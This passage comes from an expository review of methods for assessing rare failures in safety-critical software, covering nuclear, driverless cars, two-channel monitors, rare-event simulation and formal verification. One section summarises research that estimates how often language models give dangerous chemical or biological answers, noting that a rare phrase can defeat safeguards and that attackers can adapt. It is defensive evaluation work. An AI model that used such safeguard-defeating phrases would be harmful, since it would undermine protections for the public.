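The licensing of the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s shows why assessors wanted something like this. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, describe how nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand for the computerised primary protection system. A review of the plant found that 10⁻³ would be enough, partly because the simpler backup system could support a stronger claim. The regulators accepted 10⁻³, and statistical testing after licensing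 supported it. At one stage people seemed to be arguing that if they were reasonably confident of 10⁻⁴, they could treat the 10⁻³ claim as true.

Bishop and colleagues worked out when this is legitimate. Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − x that the failure probability is below y, and can say nothing more. In the worst case the system fails with probability y if she is right and fails every time if she is wrong, so the probability of failure on the next demand is

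y(1 − x) + x.

The doubt x adds in full to the probability of failure. An expert who believes that probability is 10⁻⁴ would need to be 99.91 percent confident of it to treat 10⁻³ as true, and few experts could defend that much confidence. The informal argument at Sizewell therefore fails if it rests on judgement alone.

A little testing greatly improves the bound an expert can claim. An expert who is 99 percent confident in a bound of 5 × 10⁻⁴ can claim only about 10⁻² before any tests. After 50 successful demands she can claim 5.7 × 10⁻⁴, because a system that failed often would probably have failed one of them. But she can never claim better than 5 × 10⁻⁴, even after a billion successes, because in the worst case every system that meets the bound is exactly at it. She can get below this limit if she also gives some probability, however small, to the system having no faults. Bishop and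 colleagues think experts would find that belief easier to justify than a precise confidence in some extremely small failure rate.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to self-driving cars. They imagine a company that aims for a fatality rate one hundredth of the human rate, and an assessor who is 90 percent confident that it has succeeded. She wants to be 95 percent sure that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. In the worst case, cars that meet the goal only just meet it, and the rest are only just more dangerous than human drivers, which makes them hardest to detect. Her initial odds are 9 to 1. After n miles without a death they become

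9 × e^((1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰) n),

and they reach the required 19 to 1 at 69 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's calculation, which uses no prior belief, requires 275 million. If the assessor is only 10 percent confident in the goal to begin with, she needs 476 million.

The 271.3 million miles that Waymo had reported by June 2026 fall between the two Bayesian figures. If none of those miles had involved a death and the software had never changed, the first assessor would accept that the cars matched human drivers, but the second would not. They would disagree about the evidence from before the cars reached the road.

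Strong prior belief in safety can also increase the number of miles needed after a death. Suppose the company wants to claim a rate of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ per mile and one death has occurred. A flat prior would require 1.15 billion miles, but the assessor with 90 percent confidence in the goal would need 3.9 billion. The death counts heavily against her belief that the cars are exceptionally safe, so the worst case requires more miles.

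Zhao and colleagues also consider a new software version. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles, and if she is 99 percent sure, it needs about 19 million. At 80 percent it needs about 170 million, more than the 69 million the old version needed, because she has replaced her direct confidence in the design goal with a weaker belief about how the two versions compare. For a company that releases software every few weeks, evidence that an update made the software no worse may therefore be more useful than another three months of driving.

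No single prior is the worst case for every question. The prior that gives the highest probability of failure on the next demand may give an optimistic estimate for a whole lifetime, so an assessor must search for the worst prior again for each question.

### Extending operation in steps

Developers commonly start with a few vehicles and add more if nothing goes wrong. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) uses the fault-freeness argument to calculate how fast they can add them. The developer chooses an acceptable chance of a mishap in the next stage. The *confidence horizon* is how much more the vehicles can operate without exceeding that chance, and it grows in proportion to the operation already completed without a mishap.

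If the developer wants a 95 percent chance of no mishap, the horizon depends on P₀ as follows:

| Prior probability of fault-freeness | Confidence horizon as a multiple of past operation |
|---|---|
| 7 percent | 0.04 |
| 50 percent | 0.2 |
| 82 percent | 1 |
| 92 percent | 5 |
| 95 percent | 100 |

With P₀ = 0.92, two months of safe operation justify ten more for a fleet of constant size, which is five times as much operation. If vehicles join the fleet at a steady rate, total operating hours grow with the square of the elapsed time, so the fleet reaches that limit sooner. The further calendar time justified is then √(5 + 1) − 1, or about 1.45, times the time already elapsed. A year of safe operation would justify about another year and a half.

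A sudden increase in production immediately shortens the horizon. In one example, five vehicles run for two years, then the factory begins adding ten a month, and the horizon drops to ten months. If the factory instead adds three a month for the first year before moving to ten, the horizon never falls below 15 months, which leaves more time to react if something looks wrong.

The method manages risk without removing it. The 5 percent applies to each stage, so a developer who keeps extending operation takes a new risk each time. Over an unlimited future, the worst-case chance of a mishap is still 1 − P₀, or 8 percent in this example. Bishop and colleagues describe their aim as more modest than certifying a type for its whole life, which seems the right way to see it. A regulator could use the calculation when deciding whether to allow ten more months of operation, but would still have to judge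 whether a 5 percent chance of an accident in that time is tolerable.

### A channel that may be perfect

The probability that a channel is fault-free is also useful in systems with two channels. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, studied a design with a complex main channel, A, and a much simpler channel, B, that might contain no faults. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood restate the result and extend it to systems that run continuously.

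The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

If A fails once in 10,000 hours and there is a 1 percent probability that B is imperfect, the system's failure rate is at most 10⁻⁶ per hour.

Multiplying the probability that A fails by the probability that B contains a fault is easier to justify than multiplying the failure probabilities of two redundant channels. Two programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. If A fails on a foggy approach, the fog may also affect B, so B is more likely to fail. But B either contained a fault or didn't when engineers finished building it, and the difficulty of the input doesn't change that. The bound then assumes that a faulty B fails every time A does, so nobody has to measure how often they fail together.

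Dependence can return through the assessor's estimates if both rest on the same uncertain assumption. Suppose she is 90 percent sure that the requirements are sound. If they are, A fails with probability 10⁻⁴ and B is imperfect with probability 10⁻³. If they are flawed, the probabilities are 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹. Her average estimates are 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ for A and about 1.1 × 10⁻² for B, and multiplying them gives about 2 × 10⁻⁶. Averaging the product over the two possibilities gives about 10⁻⁵, nearly five times as much, because flawed requirements make both channels worse.

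Burns and Littlewood think engineers can avoid this for one type of failure, a computer missing a deadline. In their design, channel A performs every function on hardware with advanced features, and engineers measure how long its programs take. Channel B performs only the critical functions on a simple, fixed schedule, and engineers calculate an upper limit on its running times from the code and a model of the processor. They argue that because the two methods are so different, finding an error in one estimate would give no reason to doubt the other. They also assume that the deadlines are right, since both channels could meet a deadline that was too late to keep an aircraft stable.

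Even with this result, 10⁻⁹ is hard to reach. With the same channel A, the probability that B is imperfect would have to be at most one in 100,000.

### Where the prior could come from

All these results are sensitive to the prior probability P₀, which the assessor has to supply. If P₀ is 0.5 when the assessor thought it was 0.9, the worst-case chance of failure over a future period as long as the past operating period rises from 2.6 to 17 percent.

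One possible source of confidence in a design is the developer's record. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if an assessor starts with no opinion about a method and it has succeeded in all n of its past projects, her probability that the next project will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92 percent, and 98 give 99 percent. To reduce her doubt about the next project to one in 100,000, the developer would need nearly 100,000 flawless products. The formula also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and engineers have no accepted measure of similarity between software projects.

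It is also hard to know which past products were successes. A program that has run for a million hours without failure may still contain a fault that would cause a failure once in ten million hours. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest treating such products as having a failure rate close to zero. This avoids claiming that a product is known to be perfect, but the resulting predictions are useful only over periods short enough that the small rate makes little difference.

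Confidence in the design can also come from counting faults. Suppose a team's code usually contains five dangerous faults before verification, and verification finds 99 percent of them. On average 0.05 faults remain, and if faults occur independently, the chance of none is about 95 percent. But the team can count only the faults that someone eventually found, and the rest are probably the hardest to find.

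Expert judgement is a weak substitute for such data. Strigini and Povyakalo note that people judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and quickly learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software sees few products and seldom learns their true failure rates. Even expensive, carefully checked systems have had serious faults. Bishop and colleagues recall that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

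Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed experiments to test whether compliance with a standard justifies confidence in fault-freeness, and whether that confidence leads to sound predictions. This is difficult because good safety-critical software should show no faults in its final checks or in service, which leaves little to measure. A study that followed products after assessment could expose a bad prior much more easily than it could confirm a good one. Suppose assessors had given each of 100 products a P₀ of 0.9. If 30 later revealed a dangerous fault, the assessors were clearly overconfident. If only two did, the figure might be right, or many faults might still be hidden.

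Until someone collects such data, a P₀ of 0.9 for a small, thoroughly verified program is little more than a reasonable opinion. A safety case that uses it should also show how the conclusion changes if P₀ is 0.5.

### Priors for learned components

For most learned components, developers cannot justify a substantial value of P₀. Suppose the claim is that a network labels every image correctly. If it mislabels one image in a representative test, its failure rate is above zero, so P₀ is zero. A perfect test score would leave the claim possible but give little reason to believe it. Developers also cannot prove the network correct, because they have no complete specification to prove it against.

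Bishop and colleagues accept that a zero failure rate is not generally plausible for the control functions of self-driving vehicles. They suggest *effective fault-freeness* instead, the belief that the rate is so low that it adds almost nothing to the risk over the period considered. In their example, a decision maker is 80 percent confident that a car's accident rate is at most 10⁻⁸ per kilometre, and wants a 90 percent chance of no mishap during road tests. The tests can then continue for three times the amount of past operation, so one car's first month justifies three more vehicle-months. If each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month, treating the rate as zero is a good approximation for about 100 vehicle-months, over which the chance of an accident at the assumed maximum rate would be 1 percent.

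This is useful for planning a cautious trial, but the 80 percent is an illustrative figure. The developer would have to support it with simulation, track tests and evidence from similar systems, which are least informative about conditions that nobody anticipated. The limit of 10⁻⁸ per kilometre also caps the eventual claim, as the bound of 5 × 10⁻⁴ did for Bishop and colleagues' imagined expert. At 40 kilometres an hour, it equals 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, 400 times the aircraft target. More failure-free driving could not support a lower rate without new evidence for a stricter prior.

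A more promising approach is to apply P₀ to a conventional monitor and treat the learned component as channel A. The network then needs only a measurable failure rate, and the developers try to show that the monitor is perfect. Bishop and colleagues think this could work for a vehicle in a mine or factory, where a monitor might only have to detect a fixed obstacle with a laser scanner and apply the brakes. They do not expect it to work for cars on public roads, where dangerous situations can be too complicated for a simple monitor to recognise. Stopping the car whenever the situation was unclear would make journeys take too long.

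## Simulation and estimates of rare events

Developers who cannot run a system for a billion hours can simulate its operation instead. A simulator can run much faster than real time, and a simulated crash injures nobody. But finding very rare failures takes a lot of computing, and the results are evidence about the real system only if the simulator behaves like the real world.

### The cost of plain simulation

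In *Monte Carlo simulation*, a tester draws random conditions as often as they occur in reality, runs the simulator n times and divides the number of failures by n. If each run fails with probability p, she expects np failures. Chance makes that count vary by about √(np), so the relative error of her estimate is about

1/√(np).

Estimating a failure probability p by direct simulation with an error of 10 percent requires about 100 failures. If p is 10⁻⁹ per one-hour flight, that takes about 10¹¹ runs. A computer that simulated ten flights every second would need more than 300 years. Even the three billion failure-free runs needed to support an upper bound of 10⁻⁹ would take nearly ten years.

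Almost all of this simulation time goes on runs in which nothing dangerous happens. Statisticians have developed several ways to concentrate on the dangerous runs.

### Importance sampling

In *importance sampling*, the tester draws dangerous conditions more often than they really occur and gives each resulting failure a smaller weight to compensate. If P(x) is the true probability of conditions x and q(x) is the probability with which she draws them, her estimate is

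p̂ = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a driverless car crashes only if three unrelated things happen on the same trip: the car ahead brakes hard, the road is icy and a sensor cuts out. Each has a probability of 1 in 1,000, so the probability of a crash is 10⁻⁹. In the simulation, the tester raises each probability to one half. One run in eight then ends in a crash, and each crash has a weight of (0.001/0.5)³, or 8 × 10⁻⁹. Averaged over all runs, the weight is 10⁻⁹, which matches the original probability. About 700 runs are enough for an error of 10 percent.

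The method underestimates the crash rate if the tester overlooks a way to crash. Suppose the car also crashes when a low sun shines on a white lorry, which happens on one trip in ten million. If her simulations never include a low sun, her estimate will still converge to 10⁻⁹, a hundredth of the true figure. Her calculated error will still be 10 percent, so she will have no warning.

Importance sampling is *unbiased*, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, only if q(x) is above zero wherever a failure can occur. An unbiased estimate can still be far off in almost every single experiment. If she draws the sun and the lorry together once in a million runs, an experiment of 700 runs has a 99.9 percent chance of missing them. If they do turn up, that one crash has a weight of 0.1 and pushes the estimate to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, more than a thousand times too high.

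### Hostile traffic for driving tests

Real traffic has too many possible situations for anyone to choose q by hand. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to choose it. Most of the simulated vehicles around the test car drove as people do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, the network made one of them do something hostile, such as cutting in. Each hostile move had a known probability, so the researchers could reweight any crash that followed.

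A network was trained by reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error from rewards. Ordinary training failed because almost all the data came from moments without danger. In a preliminary task, the network learned to cause crashes after the noncritical time steps, 99.3 percent of the total, were discarded.

In the main experiment, the car drove 400 metres along a two-lane highway. Feng and colleagues ran plain simulation 234 million times and found a crash rate of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per run, or about 37 crashes. In hostile traffic the car crashed in about one run in 300, and the estimate from reweighting those runs agreed with the plain one. Estimating the rate to within 30 percent took 190 million runs with plain simulation and an average of 91,000 with hostile traffic and reweighting, about 2,100 times fewer. For trips of 25 kilometres, the reduction was about 900-fold.

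One variant of the training shows how importance sampling can go wrong. When the network learned from traffic that it was itself controlling, crashes became more frequent during training, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low. The researchers could recognise the mistake because they already knew the crash rate from plain simulation. A developer estimating a rate of 10⁻⁹ would have no such figure for comparison.

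Feng and colleagues also put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other. They calculated that plain testing would have taken more than 20 million runs on each track, which is too many to drive to check the result.

### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* leaves the probabilities of events unchanged. The tester chooses a score that rises as a run approaches failure, for example as the gap to the car ahead shrinks, and sets a series of levels for it. She discards the runs that do not reach the first level, copies those that do, and continues each copy with new random events. She repeats this at every level until some runs fail. The failure probability is the product of the fractions that got through:

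P(failure) = P(reach level 1) × P(reach level 2, given level 1) × … × P(fail, given the last level).

If a tenth of the runs get through each of nine steps, the product of these fractions is 10⁻⁹. Under ideal conditions, about 8,100 runs per step, or 73,000 in total, give an error of 10 percent. Unlike multiplying the failure probabilities of redundant channels, multiplying these fractions does not require independence, because each fraction is conditional on getting through the earlier steps.

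The method requires a score that rises before the failure happens. On Qantas Flight 72, the first false spike started a 1.2-second wait, and the aircraft flew normally until the wait ended. A tester who scored simulated flights by how far the nose had dropped would have seen nothing unusual during the wait, so she would have been no more likely to keep those flights than any others.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, applied a form of splitting to language models, which write text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. They start many answers to the same prompt, pause them at intervals, and group the unfinished answers by the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it writes), which can indicate early whether an answer will be unsafe. Each group gets about the same number of continuations,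 and the group's total weight stays the same.

Suppose two of 100 unfinished answers look dangerous. Their combined weight is 0.02. The method replaces them with 50 copies, each with a weight of 0.0004, and reduces the other 98 to 50. If five of the dangerous copies end in harmful text and none of the others do, the estimate is 0.002.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however they group the answers. Poor grouping only makes it less precise, but for a very rare event this can mean that most experiments give an estimate of zero. Another limit is the accuracy of the learned evaluator that usually classifies answers as harmful or harmless. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 100,000, false alarms will far outnumber real cases of any behaviour much rarer than that.

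### Extrapolating from the largest values

*Extreme value theory* is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of distribution. A tester can fit the right type to the largest values she has seen, then estimate the largest values in a much bigger sample.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to predict how a language model would respond to far more queries than they had tested. A model's answers vary, so a query that usually gets a refusal may occasionally get dangerous instructions. They call the chance of this the query's *elicitation probability*, p, and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). If one query in n has a score of at least ψ, then for large n

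ln(1/n) ≈ aψ + b.

The method fits the constants a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies −log p for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ p falls by a third, from 6 to 4. It should fall by a third again at each step, to 2.67 for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.78 for the worst in 100,000. That last query would get a dangerous answer about one time in 60.

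The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tested the company's Claude models on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mainly forecast the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could calculate without generating many answers. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Their method underestimated the risk about a third of the time, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method.

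The line cannot predict failures from a separate mechanism absent from the sample. If one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that always defeats the model's safeguards, a test of 1,000 queries has only a 2 percent chance of including it, and the other queries provide no information about it. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could extend their forecasts to billions of queries. Extrapolating that far from 1,000 queries would span at least six orders of magnitude, and they tested no more than three.

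Angell, Singhal and colleagues combine extrapolation with importance sampling in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). They alter a model's activations to make an unsafe version, sample answers from it and reweight them to estimate each query's risk in the original model. If F(τ) is the fraction of queries whose risk is no higher than τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. For example, if one query in 100,000 exceeds the threshold, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of 100,000 new queries will exceed it.

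### Estimates from inside a neural network

Importance sampling needs to find examples of a failure to estimate its probability. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared it with a method that does not. They gave small language models with one, two and four layers random text from eight distributions, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token. For each model and distribution, they selected 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and established the true values by running the model about 4.3 billion times. Each method could use only 65,536 runs. With plain sampling, the expected number of appearances in that many runs is less than one for even the most common of these tokens.

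The importance sampling methods search for inputs that make the target token more likely. The main alternative fits a distribution to the model's activations just before it chooses a token. It splits the activations from each run into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. It then counts how many of these would produce the target token. But it treats the two parts as independent, although uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent.

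Importance sampling was more accurate overall, and both approaches beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still see a theoretical advantage in using the network's internals. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a 256-bit code scrambled from the input. Nobody could feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, so importance sampling would estimate its probability as zero. Treating the output as random gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶.

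Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens in this benchmark. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which removed the zeros. Developers could not do this in practice because they would not know the true probabilities.

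Parulekar and Liu scored the methods without this adjustment and added one of their own, which applies splitting to the activations. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the recombination method on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, recombination beat splitting because it tends to overestimate. Overestimating may be the better kind of error for a safety case, but a developer needs to know the size of the error before relying on it. Splitting in activation space can also reach activations that no text would produce. Parulekar and Liu regard their estimates as diagnostic evidence and say the method cannot certify a system as safe.

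*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses no samples. It starts with the mean, variance and other statistics of a network's inputs and calculates how each layer changes them. For networks with four hidden layers, its mean squared error was in some cases less than a hundredth of sampling's for the same amount of computing. Its advantage over sampling grew as the event became rarer. But these networks were untrained, with random weights, and their inputs followed a simple known distribution. A trained network may have dependencies between its activations that the approximation misses.

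### Finding failures and estimating how often they occur

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes estimating the probability of rare events from exploring what those events are like. Developers need both, and evidence of one kind is a poor substitute for the other.

Finding a single failure by search refutes a claim that the failure cannot happen and lets engineers study and repair its cause, but it is weak evidence of how often the failure occurs. Feng and colleagues' hostile traffic made the car crash about 20,000 times as often as ordinary traffic did, so without the weights, the raw number of crashes would have greatly overstated the crash rate in ordinary traffic. Jones and colleagues point out that searching for bad prompts can turn up some that no user would type.

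An unsuccessful search is just as hard to interpret, because the failure may be absent or the search may have missed it. Ten thousand failed attempts to break a system do not support the claim that its failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. The zero-failure bound assumes tests drawn at random from the operational profile, but the attacker tried only what they thought of.

### The smallest probabilities checked

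Researchers can check an estimate only where somebody can also find the true value, usually by running plain simulation for a very long time.

| Work | Rare event | Smallest probability checked | Source of the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | A crash in a simulated 400-metre drive | 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per run | 234 million plain runs, with about 37 crashes |
| Jones and colleagues | The most dangerous query in a large set | About 10⁻⁵ (one query in 90,000) | Measurement of every query in the set |
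| Wu and Hilton, Parulekar and Liu | A small language model choosing a particular token | About 10⁻⁹ per input | 4.3 billion plain runs |

Parulekar and Liu calculate that at a probability of 10⁻⁹, the "true" value is based on about four occurrences and has a standard error of 48 percent. This probability is also per input, whereas the aircraft target is per hour. At ten inputs a second, it corresponds to 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, 36,000 times the target. The driving result is similar, at about 4 × 10⁻⁵ crashes per hour if the car travels at 100 kilometres an hour. At ten inputs a second, the aircraft target is equivalent to 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁴ per input. To check an estimate that low, researchers would need 36 trillion plain runs to expect a single failure.

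### Whether the simulator is right

All the driving results above concern a simulated world. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), researchers at the driving technology company Mobileye argue that validating such a world is as hard as validating the car.

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" gives a hypothetical example in which engineers have compared a simulator with reality for one driving policy, the software that decides what the car does. The simulated and real accident probabilities agree to within 10⁻⁹. The engineers then change the policy, and with a probability of 10⁻⁸ the new version does something strange that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. The old version never did this, so the simulator could have predicted its accident rate accurately without modelling how people would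 react. Such a simulator would miss a danger ten times as large as the error that the engineers thought they had ruled out.

Importance sampling, splitting and more computing can make an estimate of the simulator's failure rate more precise, but they can't correct for differences between the simulator and the real world. Feng and colleagues showed that traffic trained against one driving model could accurately test another. However, they took the true crash rate from the same simulator, so their result shows that the sampling method works for a new driving policy, but not that the simulator is still realistic for one. They built their traffic from records of how people drive, and people may behave differently around a car that drives in an unfamiliar way.

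The argument proves that a simulator's good agreement for one policy does not guarantee good agreement for another. It does not show how often a simulator will be wrong. The argument matters much less for common failures, which developers can also check on the road.

One reply is to validate the simulator in parts. Engineers can measure braking on ice or the noise in a radar signal many times, and the results should hold whichever policy is driving. In the earlier example of hard braking, ice and a sensor fault, 100,000 recorded trips would contain about 100 cases of each, enough to check each model separately. The trips would almost certainly include no case of all three together, so the engineers would still have to assume that the models remain accurate in combination. Feng and colleagues' track tests go further by using a real car on a real road, which removes much of the doubt about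 the vehicle. The other drivers were still virtual, and virtual drivers are the part of the simulator that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues question.

Another reply is to include the simulator's error in the bound:

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + ε,

where ε is the rate of failures that the simulator cannot reproduce. This is sound, but the developer needs real driving to estimate ε. Even if Waymo's whole record contained no such failure, it would only put ε below 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the bound on the real rate could not be lower than that, however small the simulated rate was. A developer might prefer a safety factor and assume that the real rate is at most ten times the simulated one. That can cover crashes whose frequency the simulator gets wrong, but if the simulator gives a kind of crash no chance of happening, ten times zero is still zero.

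These replies work best for equipment whose physical setting is well understood and does not react unexpectedly to what the equipment does. They can also make simulation useful for a car with a target of 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶ per hour. At 10⁻⁹, almost all the remaining doubt is about the simulator, and only real experience or an argument about the design can reduce it.

Testers of language models avoid part of this problem because they can run the actual model, but they still have to choose the queries. Wu and Hilton used random strings of independent tokens, which do not resemble real conversations. Jones and colleagues assumed that future queries would come from the same distribution as the test queries. They acknowledge that attackers may change their queries in response to the model, and that people may start using it in new ways.

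## Proof that a failure cannot happen

A mathematical proof can cover every situation, including those too rare to turn up in a billion hours, while simulation and testing cover only the situations tried. Proof is therefore the strongest support available for a correctness policy.

In *formal verification*, engineers write a specification of exactly what the system must or must not do, and a model of how the system behaves. They then prove that the model meets the specification for every possible input, usually with software that searches for the proof or checks each step.

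### Two valves that must never open together

Suppose two valves, A and B, feed the same tank in a chemical plant, and the two liquids explode if they flow in together. A controller reads the operators' requests and sets both valves ten times a second. The specification requires that A and B are never open at the same time.

In the first design, the controller opens a valve if an operator has requested it and the other valve is closed. The plant has three permitted states: both valves closed, only A open and only B open. Each state allows four combinations of requests, which makes 12 cases. In 11 of them, the next state is also permitted. In the remaining case, both valves are closed and both requests arrive in the same tenth of a second, so the controller opens both valves.

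A tester could easily miss this. If the requests coincide once in a billion updates, she would have to run the plant for three years, on average, to see it. An engineer who checks the 12 cases finds it in minutes.

The second design gives priority to valve A:

- open A if an operator has requested it and B is closed;
- open B if an operator has requested it, A is closed and the controller is not about to open A.

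Now all 12 cases lead to a permitted state. The plant starts with both valves closed, and no update can take it from a permitted state to the forbidden one, so it never reaches the forbidden state. This proof by induction holds for any operating time, including a billion hours, and it needs no operational profile because it covers every sequence of requests.

Real programs have far too many states to list, so verification tools apply much the same logic to large sets of states at once.

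### What the proof assumes

The proof concerns commands in a model. It supports a claim about the real plant only if several other things are true:

- Each valve closes fully within a tenth of a second. If A takes two seconds, liquid will still be flowing through it when the controller opens B.
- The controller's record of the valves is correct, even after a power cut. It must not restart with A recorded as closed when A is stuck open.
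- Nobody can open a valve by hand or through another circuit.
- The program, compiler and processor behave as the model describes.
- The specification covers the whole danger. If a little of liquid A left in the pipe is enough for an explosion, taking turns is not safe either.

Engineers can often replace a doubtful assumption with a better one. They might fit a switch that detects when a valve has fully closed, and make the controller wait for its signal. The proof then depends on the switch, which has its own failure rate, instead of on how fast the valves move.

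A specification can also be too weak. A controller that never opened either valve would satisfy this one. Engineers would therefore add a requirement that a requested valve must eventually open. The second design violates that requirement if the requests for A never stop.

### How verified software has fared

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program requires. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested it alongside ordinary compilers by generating random C programs, compiling each one with several compilers and comparing the results. Over three years they found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong machine code without warning.

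Yang and colleagues also found errors in CompCert at first, but these came from outside the proof. Some were in an unverified early stage that prepared the C program for the verified stages. Another came from the model of the target processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The developers had repaired these faults by early 2011. CompCert's latest version was then the only compiler in which Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code errors, after testing it for about six processor-years.

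Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three verified distributed systems in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. Such systems keep consistent copies of the same data on many computers and are hard to program correctly. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. Some could crash a server or give a client a wrong answer. Most were in the thin layer of ordinary code that connects a verified program to the network, the disk and its users, and the rest were in the specifications and the verification tools. The researchers then built a tool to test these places, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

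Both studies suggest that proof works very well on the code it covers and that the remaining faults are mostly in the interfaces and assumptions around that code. Developers of a verified system should therefore concentrate their testing there. But neither study shows how often an assessor should expect a proved property to be false. Estimating that rate would require a count of all the proved properties, as well as the ones that failed.

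Nobody seems to collect such figures routinely even now, a gap that Littlewood and Strigini complained about in 2011. If ten of 1,000 comparable proofs were known to have been wrong about the real product, an assessor could start with a doubt of about 1 percent and use it in the Bayesian calculations described earlier. Without such a record, she has to rely on her own judgement.

### Why nobody can prove "detect every pedestrian"

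The valve specification works because "open" has an exact meaning. To a computer, a camera image is a grid of numbers, so a proof that a network detects every pedestrian would need a formula for deciding which grids show a pedestrian. The formula would have to include a person in a wheelchair, a child in a dinosaur costume and somebody whose foot is just visible behind a van, but exclude a poster of a runner. An engineer who could write such a formula could run it in the car instead of the network.

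Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, observe that machine learning is most successful in tasks where a concise specification is difficult or impossible to write. Labelled examples replace the specification, but each gives the right answer for only one input. If developers tried to cover the other inputs systematically by describing scenes with yes-or-no features, such as rain, darkness or a crowded pavement, 30 features would give more than a billion combinations, and each would need its own examples.

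Rueß and Burton suggest deriving the requirement from the safety of the whole car. Engineers first define the safe states, then work out what information about the surroundings the braking software needs to keep the car in them. For example, a car travelling at 15 metres a second and braking at 7.5 metres per second squared stops in 15 metres. If delays are ignored and the software brakes as soon as the reported distance to an obstacle falls to 20 metres, the network can overestimate the distance by up to 5 metres without causing a collision.

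This gives the network an exact target for the distance to a real obstacle, but the network receives only an image. To prove that the network always meets the target, engineers would need a mathematical model of how every possible street scene produces an image.

Researchers have therefore concentrated on properties that they can state in terms of the inputs alone. The most common is *local robustness*. A network is robust at an image x, with margin δ, if it gives the same answer for every image x′ in which

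|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ for every pixel i.

A proof that a network gives the same answer for an image x and every similar image rules out a real kind of failure, in which changes too small for a person to notice make the network mislabel an image. But the proof does not show that the answer is correct, so a network that misses the pedestrian in x and in every similar image counts as perfectly robust. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) criticizes research on robustness for this reason, since a car needs accurate perception.

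### ACAS Xu and its 45 networks

Verification is much easier if a network's inputs are physical quantities. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises when and how sharply to turn away from another aircraft. Its designers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns that certified aircraft computers might not have enough memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table in a total of less than 3 megabytes.

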